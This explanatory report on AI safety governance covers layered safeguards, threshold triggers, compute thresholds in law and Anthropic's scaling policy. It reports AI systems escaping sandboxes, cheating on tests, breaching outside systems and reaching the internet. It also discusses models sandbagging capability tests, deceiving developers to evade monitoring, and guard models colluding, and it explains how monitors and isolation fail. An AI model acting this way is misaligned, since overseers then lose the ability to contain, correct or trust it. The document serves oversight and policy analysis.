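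The table records judgements that Dung and Mai call exploratory. A "yes" could mean a 2% or a 90% chance of failure, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from the table. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying discussion that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which are probably the safeguards most likely to fail for different reasons. They make a good case that combining similar training methods adds little protection, but their analysis is much less informative about combining training with safeguards outside the model.

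### The layers that were missing in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what went wrong with its safeguards.

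Alignment training had not made the models stay reliably within their assigned tasks, and many tried to cheat on the test. The isolated environment then failed to contain them.

OpenAI had left out other layers, including the instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It was also not running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how significant those signs were.

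This makes the incident an imperfect example of correlated failure. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that OpenAI already had a strategy of reducing risk through a "layered safety stack". But much of the stack was missing during the July tests. Yet a decision to test models with reduced safeguards can itself be a shared cause of failure, since it removes several layers at once. Multiplying the failure rates of OpenAI's product safeguards would have given a reassuring number that did not apply to these tests.

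OpenAI's later tests suggest that the missing layers could have helped. It found that its product instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during such tests by a factor of more than 100. When it replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

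The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training got past the network restrictions and reached the internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Isolation had failed again, but this time another safeguard detected the breach. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how often monitoring would miss a model that was trying to avoid detection.

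Most of OpenAI's changes since July either add safeguards where they were missing or make safeguards less dependent on one another. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes two separate network barriers for high-risk work, one around the isolated environment and one around the wider group of computers. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain capability use tools during reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

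The technical report also argues that security controls must be independent of one another, because groups of AI agents can search for gaps quickly and thoroughly. Simply multiplying failure rates is also misleading because it assumes that failures happen by chance. An opponent who can try thousands of times and learn from each attempt will find a rare gap much sooner than chance would suggest, so even independent layers may protect less well than the multiplied rates imply.

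### Four layers and what they have in common

By November 2026, OpenAI had organised its protections into four layers, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Model alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful. Sandboxing, the isolation that failed in July, limits what the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring detects trouble so that people can intervene.

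OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves towards release. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, the company depends heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. Employees and customers later give the model access to more systems, so alignment and controls on its actions become more important. At each stage, the company reviews whether the combined safeguards are enough.

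These layers differ from one another much more than three ways of training a model on feedback do. A bug in a sandbox, for instance, doesn't make a monitor worse at reading a model's reasoning. But a growing capability gap could weaken several layers together. A more capable model is better at finding holes in a sandbox. OpenAI has found that monitoring also gets harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

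Capability also affects the evidence about whether the layers work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, developers could misjudge several safeguards at once. However, OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests still had some value.

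Using AI to guard AI might create another shared cause of failure. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and argues that this will let safeguards improve along with the models. That could narrow the capability gap between the two. But if the guard models come from the same family as the models they watch, they may share blind spots or collude.

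A new safeguard can also look more independent than it is. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It doesn't rely on the code of individual research projects, and it blocks all requests if it breaks down, so a decision to stop a model is less likely to fail. But Control Room acts only after a monitor or a person has decided to intervene, so it can't catch anything they both miss and shouldn't count as an independent fifth layer.

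Safeguards at different companies can also fail for the same reason. After several developers disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems, ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reported that misconfigurations at a single testing firm could explain the escapes. They can't explain all of them, because OpenAI's report traces the Hugging Face breach to flaws in software that OpenAI hosted itself. Still, if several companies use the same outside tester, an error by that tester could weaken safeguards at all of them.

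Nobody has a good estimate of how often such causes defeat several layers at once. Such an estimate could go in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

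### What climate policy can and can't show

Climate policy has a long record of measures that researchers can compare, which AI governance lacks. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They asked, among other questions, whether combinations of policies cut emissions more than single policies.

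They used a statistical method that compares countries with one another to search for sudden, large drops in carbon dioxide emissions from the buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors. They found 69, with an average reduction of 19.4%. They then checked which policies the country had adopted or tightened within two years of each drop. They matched 63 of the drops to at least one policy, and about 70% of those 63 to two or more.

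Most types of policy were associated with larger emissions reductions when they were part of a mix. In the buildings sector, for example, bans and phase-outs were associated with a drop of about 32% in a mix and 13% alone. The exception was taxation (here including carbon taxes and emissions trading), which did about as well alone as in a mix, or better, in every sector.

The study's evidence is too weak to support the unqualified claim in OECD's summary, *what works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025), that mixes are more effective than stand-alone policies. Stechemesser and colleagues can't rule out that one policy in a mix caused most of the drop in emissions, or that another weakened the effect. They also started from successes, so the 70% figure doesn't show how often mixes fail. And governments adopt climate policies so often that several may occur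 around the time of the same drop even if only one contributed to it.

The study offers some support for portfolios in general. It suggests that measures can strengthen each other, and that people should compare a proposed mix with its strongest measure alone. A single AI measure may, like carbon pricing, achieve most of what a larger package would.

But the study provides almost no evidence about defence in depth, where one safeguard is a backup in case another fails. Climate policies in a mix mostly complement each other. For example, a subsidy can help a household buy an electric car, while a fuel tax discourages driving the old one. Partial success is also valuable in climate policy because each tonne of avoided emissions helps, whereas a safeguard that stops most attempts at a catastrophe may still let one succeed. An attacker or a misaligned model might also search for gaps in the safeguards,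 which emissions don't do.

### Choosing safeguards that fail for different reasons

A weaker safeguard can protect better than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons. In the three-layer example, the third layer fails 10% of the time, any two layers fail together about 2.65% of the time, and all three fail together 2.05% of the time. Suppose officials replace the third layer with one that fails half the time, but for reasons unrelated to the other two. All three would then fail together only 1.33% of the time. The original would be the better choice only if the replacement failed more than 77% of the time.

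But if the shared cause is rare, occurring only 0.01% of the time, the replacement is worth having only if it fails less than about 11% of the time. So Dung and Mai's advice to prefer unusual safeguards, even less reliable ones, is right when shared causes account for much of the danger. The evidence from AI suggests that they often do, but it is too limited to determine how much reliability to give up.

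Officials can look for shared causes of failure without knowing these probabilities. They can ask whether two safeguards use the same model, software or supplier, whether one manager could switch off both, and whether both depend on the same untested belief about how AI systems behave.

In the biological weapons example, officials might compare adding a second filter on a model's answers with screening DNA orders. Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without either filter. DNA screening would still work, because other companies carry it out independently of the model. It could add more protection than the second filter, even if it misses many more of the attempts it is supposed to stop. Better information security would make the theft less likely.

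## How does a threshold trigger work, and when does it stop measuring danger?

A company that has chosen safeguards that fail for different reasons must still decide when to put them in place. It could apply its strictest safeguards to every model, but it would spend most of the money on models that can't do much harm. A trigger avoids this by tying the safeguards to something people can observe.

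### The six parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs the indicator, level and response of an if-then commitment, plus a way to measure the indicator, a deadline, and someone with the authority to decide that a model has crossed the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a trigger in the European Union's AI Act that has all six. The indicator is training compute and the level is 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers calculate the figure themselves. Under the Act's preamble, they should count pre-training (the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of data), the generation of artificial training data, and fine-tuning (later training that adapts the model). A developer whose model crosses the level has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from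 theft. The developer can try to show that its model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the level.

A fault in any one part can disable the whole trigger. Two companies that count compute differently could report different figures for identical models. Without a deadline, a company could debate a test result for months while customers use the model. And if the required response is a security system that doesn't exist yet, crossing the threshold has no effect until the system is built.

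### What a trigger can measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes four kinds of threshold, based on risk, outcomes, capability or compute. In general, the closer an indicator is to actual harm, the harder it is to measure before the harm happens.

Risk thresholds come closest to measuring danger directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, limits failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours. Test flights can't show that a plane meets this limit, because a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers have to calculate the failure rate from how often parts fail and how one failure leads to another.

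AI developers have no comparable list of parts and failure rates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a meeting that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the AI Action Summit, urges caution about the analogy with nuclear power and aviation. Participants pointed out that frontier systems are new and constantly changing, that data on past incidents are scarce, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in many ways. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

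That objection is a good reason to start work on risk thresholds now, but it doesn't make today's estimates reliable. A reactor has far fewer ways to cause a catastrophe than a general-purpose model does. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide a value judgement. Even a perfect risk estimate wouldn't settle how much risk people should accept.

With an outcome threshold, a developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus, and writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them. Testers then check whether the model would make possible any scenario that would be impossible without it. This test accounts for the attacker's other resources, which an ordinary capability score leaves out, but it can't detect a danger that nobody wrote a scenario for.

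Developers' own safety frameworks usually use capability thresholds. One such threshold might be whether a model can give clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but Heim and Koessler list several problems with measuring it. Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change the result. A developer can choose tests on which its model does badly, and a deceptive model could underperform on purpose. Testers also can't start until training is under way.

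Compute is the easiest trigger to measure, but its link to harm is the least direct. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. None of these relationships is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

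### Where to set the level

Suppose models become dangerous when their true score on some capability test reaches 100. The best models gain 3 points a month, and the planned response takes 4 months to put in place. Scores will rise by 12 points in that time, so the response has to begin by the time the true score reaches 88.

The test is also imprecise. Suppose its standard error is 5 points, which means that the measured score typically misses the true score by about that much. If officials set the trigger at 88, a model with a true score of 88 would have a 50% chance of scoring below it. To have a 95% chance of catching that model, they need to set the trigger 1.645 standard errors lower:

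*T* = 100 − (3 × 4) − (1.645 × 5) ≈ 80

So the trigger should be set 20 points below the danger level, which allows 12 points for the time the response takes and about 8 for errors in the test.

But a low trigger can cause false alarms. If progress stalls and the best model stays at a true score of 75, it may still set off the trigger even though it isn't about to become dangerous.

| Trigger level | Chance of missing a model at 88 | Chance of a false alarm for a model at 75 |
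|---|---|---|
| 88 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 84 | 21% | 4% |
| 80 | 5% | 16% |
| 76 | 1% | 42% |

The 95% standard is not inherently right. If a missed alarm could lead to thousands of deaths and a false one would only delay a product, officials might want 99%, which would put the trigger at about 76. A developer that has to pause work at every alarm would probably argue for a higher trigger.

A more precise test reduces both missed models and false alarms, while moving the trigger reduces one and increases the other. With a standard error of 2 points, officials could set the trigger near 85, still catch 95% of models at 88, and almost never get a false alarm from a model at 75. If a company builds its safeguards in advance and needs only one month to switch them on, officials can raise the trigger to about 89, even with the original test.

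The calculation assumes that someone runs the test at the right moment. If developers test only every three months, the true score can rise 9 points between tests, so the trigger must be set at about 71 to give the same protection. More frequent testing helps, but mostly when the errors in different tests are independent. If the testers never find the prompts that bring out a model's full ability, for example, every test might read 10 points too low. A trigger at 80 would then typically fire when the true score was 90, leaving a little over three months for a response that takes four.

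The pace of progress may also change. If scores began to rise by 6 points a month, the trigger would have to be near 68, and a trigger at 80 would give too little warning even if the test were perfect. Progress may not be steady. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions could do almost no arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly in versions trained with more than about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A model that went from 70 to 100 in one step would pass the trigger and the danger level at the same time.

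Some researchers think such leaps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct answer counts as wrong. If so, testers could get earlier warning by giving partial credit. But partial credit can also mislead, because safety often depends on whether the model gets the whole task right.

### Compute thresholds in law

The main frontier AI laws avoid most of these measurement problems by using compute to decide which models they cover.

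| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Adopted June 2024, with the rules for these models enforceable from August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about training plans, security and test results | Issued October 2023, revoked 2025 |
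| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

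The European figure is the most disputed. The Commission can change it without new legislation, and an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The figure was still 10²⁵ in July, when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) compared it with the American laws. Amendments to the Act have also come into force, including new arrangements for AI-enabled machinery (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

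US President Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office. Crowell & Moring describe a more recent order that sets up a voluntary system for frontier models. The order contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count.

The three state laws have grown more alike. Governor Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. They replaced the original test for large developers, which was based on compute spending, with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million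 for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois adopted the same maximum fines (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford to comply, but not to which are dangerous. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run at about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about prices. A well-funded start-up with no customers could pay that. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, such a start-up would have to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework, and the fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

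These laws also contain a second threshold, which companies set themselves. A large developer in New York has to define, in its own framework, the level at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and explain what it will do about models that reach it. The state can fine the company for breaking that framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, has the same arrangement. In Illinois, an independent auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had followed a threshold set far too high.

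The state laws also have a trigger based on events that have already happened, which is incident reporting. An event is usually easier to establish than a capability, but the warning comes late. Most of the incidents that New York and Illinois count as critical involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or causing catastrophic damage, its developer would have to report the incident only if it met this last definition.

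### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for the limited purpose of determining which models a developer has to report and test. They propose that the test results then determine which safeguards each model needs.

Heim and Koessler argue that the burden of a duty should match the quality of the evidence behind it. Crossing a compute threshold is weak evidence of danger, so it should lead mainly to notification and testing, which cost relatively little. A test that finds a dangerous capability is stronger evidence and can justify expensive safeguards. They also accept some precautions based on compute alone, such as good security during a large training run, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

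Compute suits the first stage because a company planning a large training run can estimate the figure before training starts, and so can have its security ready before there is a model to steal. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a firm that rents out chips can see how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or designs. A developer that trains with less compute to avoid the rules will generally get a weaker model, unless it has found a more efficient method.

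Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that a regulator relying only on capability tests would have to require them for every new model. Most of those thousands of tests would find nothing, and start-ups would struggle to pay for them. The number of users can't replace compute as the trigger, because nobody knows it until after release.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from a company that builds AI models, makes the opposing case. It first questions the link between compute and capability, because cleaner data, better designs and better fine-tuning can all improve a model without more compute. Cohere cites Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

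That example is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' sizes, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one trained briefly. It also doesn't show a low-compute model overtaking the leaders. Transformer pointed out around the same time that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Cohere's argument about the link between capability and risk is stronger. A language model that searches a historical archive is much less dangerous than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes, regardless of their training compute. Cohere compares judging AI risk by compute to judging electrical risk by wattage, which doesn't separate a refrigerator from a dangling live wire. Heim and Koessler largely agree, and think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would deal with discrimination in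 hiring, for instance, through rules on how employers use AI.

Cohere also expects developers to game the thresholds. Under the 2023 US order, the lower limit of 10²³ applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer could have avoided it by mixing in enough other data. Training compute is also hard to count when a product passes each request through several models in turn. Adding up the compute for all the models could exaggerate the danger, while counting each one separately could miss what they can do together.

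The two sides agree that compute is an imperfect measure and that regulators should combine it with others. Most importantly, the second stage can correct only one kind of mistake. Testing will clear a harmless model that the filter picks out, after the developer has lost some time and money, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler's design therefore deals well with Cohere's complaint about needless scrutiny, but much less well with the complaint about small, dangerous models.

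A regulator can reduce the second problem by setting the compute threshold low or adding another way for a model to qualify. The EU has added one by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. New York defines a frontier model by compute alone, although a new state office will be able to recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028.

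Cohere suggests examining whichever models score in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests. This would keep pace with progress automatically. But someone would have to test every model to find the top ones, an expense that a compute filter avoids, and a developer could deliberately make its model score badly.

### How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If *C*₀ is the compute a capability needs today and efficiency doubles every *d* months, then the compute needed after *t* months is

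*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found a faster rate, with better algorithms having the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, the capability would take 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, a sixteenth of the original amount.

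The European Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If the nine-month rate has held since then, by December 2026 a developer could match a June 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only about 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. The rate comes from studies of older image and language models, so the true figure could be quite different.

Computing power has also been getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of machine-learning computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and they put the cost of a 10²⁵ training run at about $7 million in 2024. If both trends continued for 2.1 years, the same capability would cost about $500,000, which many more companies and universities, and some criminal groups, could afford.

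The compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, even as some capable ones fall below it. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Crowell & Moring wrote in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

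Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on what they want to catch. If they want to find the first model with a new dangerous ability, they should watch the largest training runs, and raise the threshold as those runs grow and older models prove harmless. If they want to find every model with a known dangerous ability, they should lower it as efficiency improves, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long. The AI Act's definition refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests the first aim, and on that reading the European threshold is too low. An official mainly worried that models trained with little compute could help people make weapons might conclude that it is too high.

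A threshold designed for the second aim may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler point out that a given capability can become less dangerous if society adapts, for example because software companies use AI to fix flaws before attackers find them. Lowering the threshold also applies it to smaller developers, so regulators have more companies to oversee.

Improvements after pre-training make the compute count less informative. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still recommend counting only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and that constant recounting would be impractical because other companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They would allow for later improvements by setting the threshold perhaps ten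 times lower. Legislators have mostly chosen to count the extra compute instead. New York and Illinois include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. That choice looks better the more compute developers use for reinforcement learning, since counting only pre-training could then miss much of the training that made the model capable.

None of these definitions counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%, although the training compute is unchanged. Transformer raised a similar concern about OpenAI's o1, whose abilities seemed to depend less on training compute, and suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for answers. But a developer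 can't know before release how much compute users will devote to a problem.

Distilled models are even harder to capture with a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it many of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, whereas California's law has no explicit provision for them, according to a comparison on JD Supra. The amended New York law dropped the clause. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distilled it into one that needed 5 × 10²⁴, the large model would be a frontier model in all three states, but the small one probably would not.

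### What experts think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about many of these choices. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University invited 379 people in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

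They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (an average of 1.56). They also agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20), and that different purposes should have different kinds of threshold (1.13).

Respondents were most divided on whether any thresholds should use compute at all, with the average showing only slight support (0.28). Part of the split was between industry and everyone else. Private-sector experts leaned slightly against using compute to select models for further testing (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Companies would pay for the extra testing, which may explain some of the gap, but they also know more about how capability depends on compute. Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in private companies, so the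 industry average is rough.

The experts were more certain about some of what should happen after a model crosses a capability threshold. They agreed that the developer should add safeguards (1.23) and tell an independent public body (1.16), but were less enthusiastic about pausing development if the developer couldn't make the model safe enough (0.83). They also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), so the response part of many triggers is unfinished. The average rating was exactly zero on whether a developer should be strictly barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because experts distrusted the available risk estimates.

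Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their survey. They never asked participants whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questions may have suggested that they are. Some participants still raised doubts in written comments. A separate public consultation with 45 participants produced a similar pattern on compute: 26 wanted to use it alongside other measures, 3 thought it was enough on its own, and 4 strongly opposed using it.

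Experts disagreed most strongly with the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They didn't want governments to set them alone either (−0.42), and preferred panels that included companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08). They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence where thresholds are set (1.54). New York and Illinois have nevertheless left each large developer to set its own capability thresholds.

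## What has happened when AI developers reached their own thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest public records of how developers act when a model reaches a threshold they set themselves. Both wrote thresholds in 2023, before any law required them, and both have since had models at or near one.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. The policy was built around "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Ordinary models needed ASL-2 safeguards, while a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models.

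Under the policy, Anthropic would also pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models got ahead of its ability to safeguard them.

In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the threat of a delay would push its own staff to finish the safeguards. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments might write it into law. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade everyone else to act.

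Holden Karnofsky, whose playbook appeared earlier, helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. The policy also always had an escape clause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

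The second version loosened the measurement rules as well. The first had called for tests that left a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing couldn't support such precise predictions. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits to some small lapses in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

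### The threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that there was a low risk of a model helping a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. No test had shown that a model could give such help.

Nine months later, Anthropic still didn't know whether its models were dangerous. They passed most of the quick tests for dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic couldn't confidently say they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

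The score at which a threshold triggers action depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a score of 100 and the test has a standard error of 5 points. A company that acts unless it is 95% sure the model is *below* the threshold will start acting at a measured score of about 92. A government that acts only when it is 95% sure the model is *above* the threshold will wait until about 108. Anthropic used something like the first rule for its own safeguards, but to persuade anyone else it needed evidence that would satisfy the second. This is probably why the threshold worked inside the company but not outside it.

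The effects inside Anthropic were substantial. The company built classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) without something very much like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a written requirement gave them a reason to cooperate. This is an insider's view, since Karnofsky advised on the policy, but Karnofsky also doubts whether the jailbreak work deserved so much of the company's energy and thinks the focus on protecting weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security.

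The security requirements were also less fixed than they looked. According to Karnofsky, some people thought ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it didn't. Anthropic's version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the safeguards, settled this by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover. Its reasoning was plausible, since a novice trying to make a weapon is more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. But a trigger doesn't tightly bind a company that can redefine the required response in the month it falls due.

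### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The next thresholds were harder to assess. One concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

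Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. It also dropped the language that implied a pause.

Anthropic had several reasons. It had found thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a company that warned of danger was less likely to get a response. And one company might be unable to implement some safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

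Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next important thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the implied safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The old policy also gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because saying it had would trigger requirements they couldn't meet.

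The underlying problem was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. It conceded that this had not yet happened and that it was rewriting the policy in anticipation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and report every three to six months on the risks from its models. Security against theft by states has moved to the recommendations for the industry.

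A few stronger promises remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors and has a model that can automate top-level research, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is well protected, it promises to delay until it matches their protections. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

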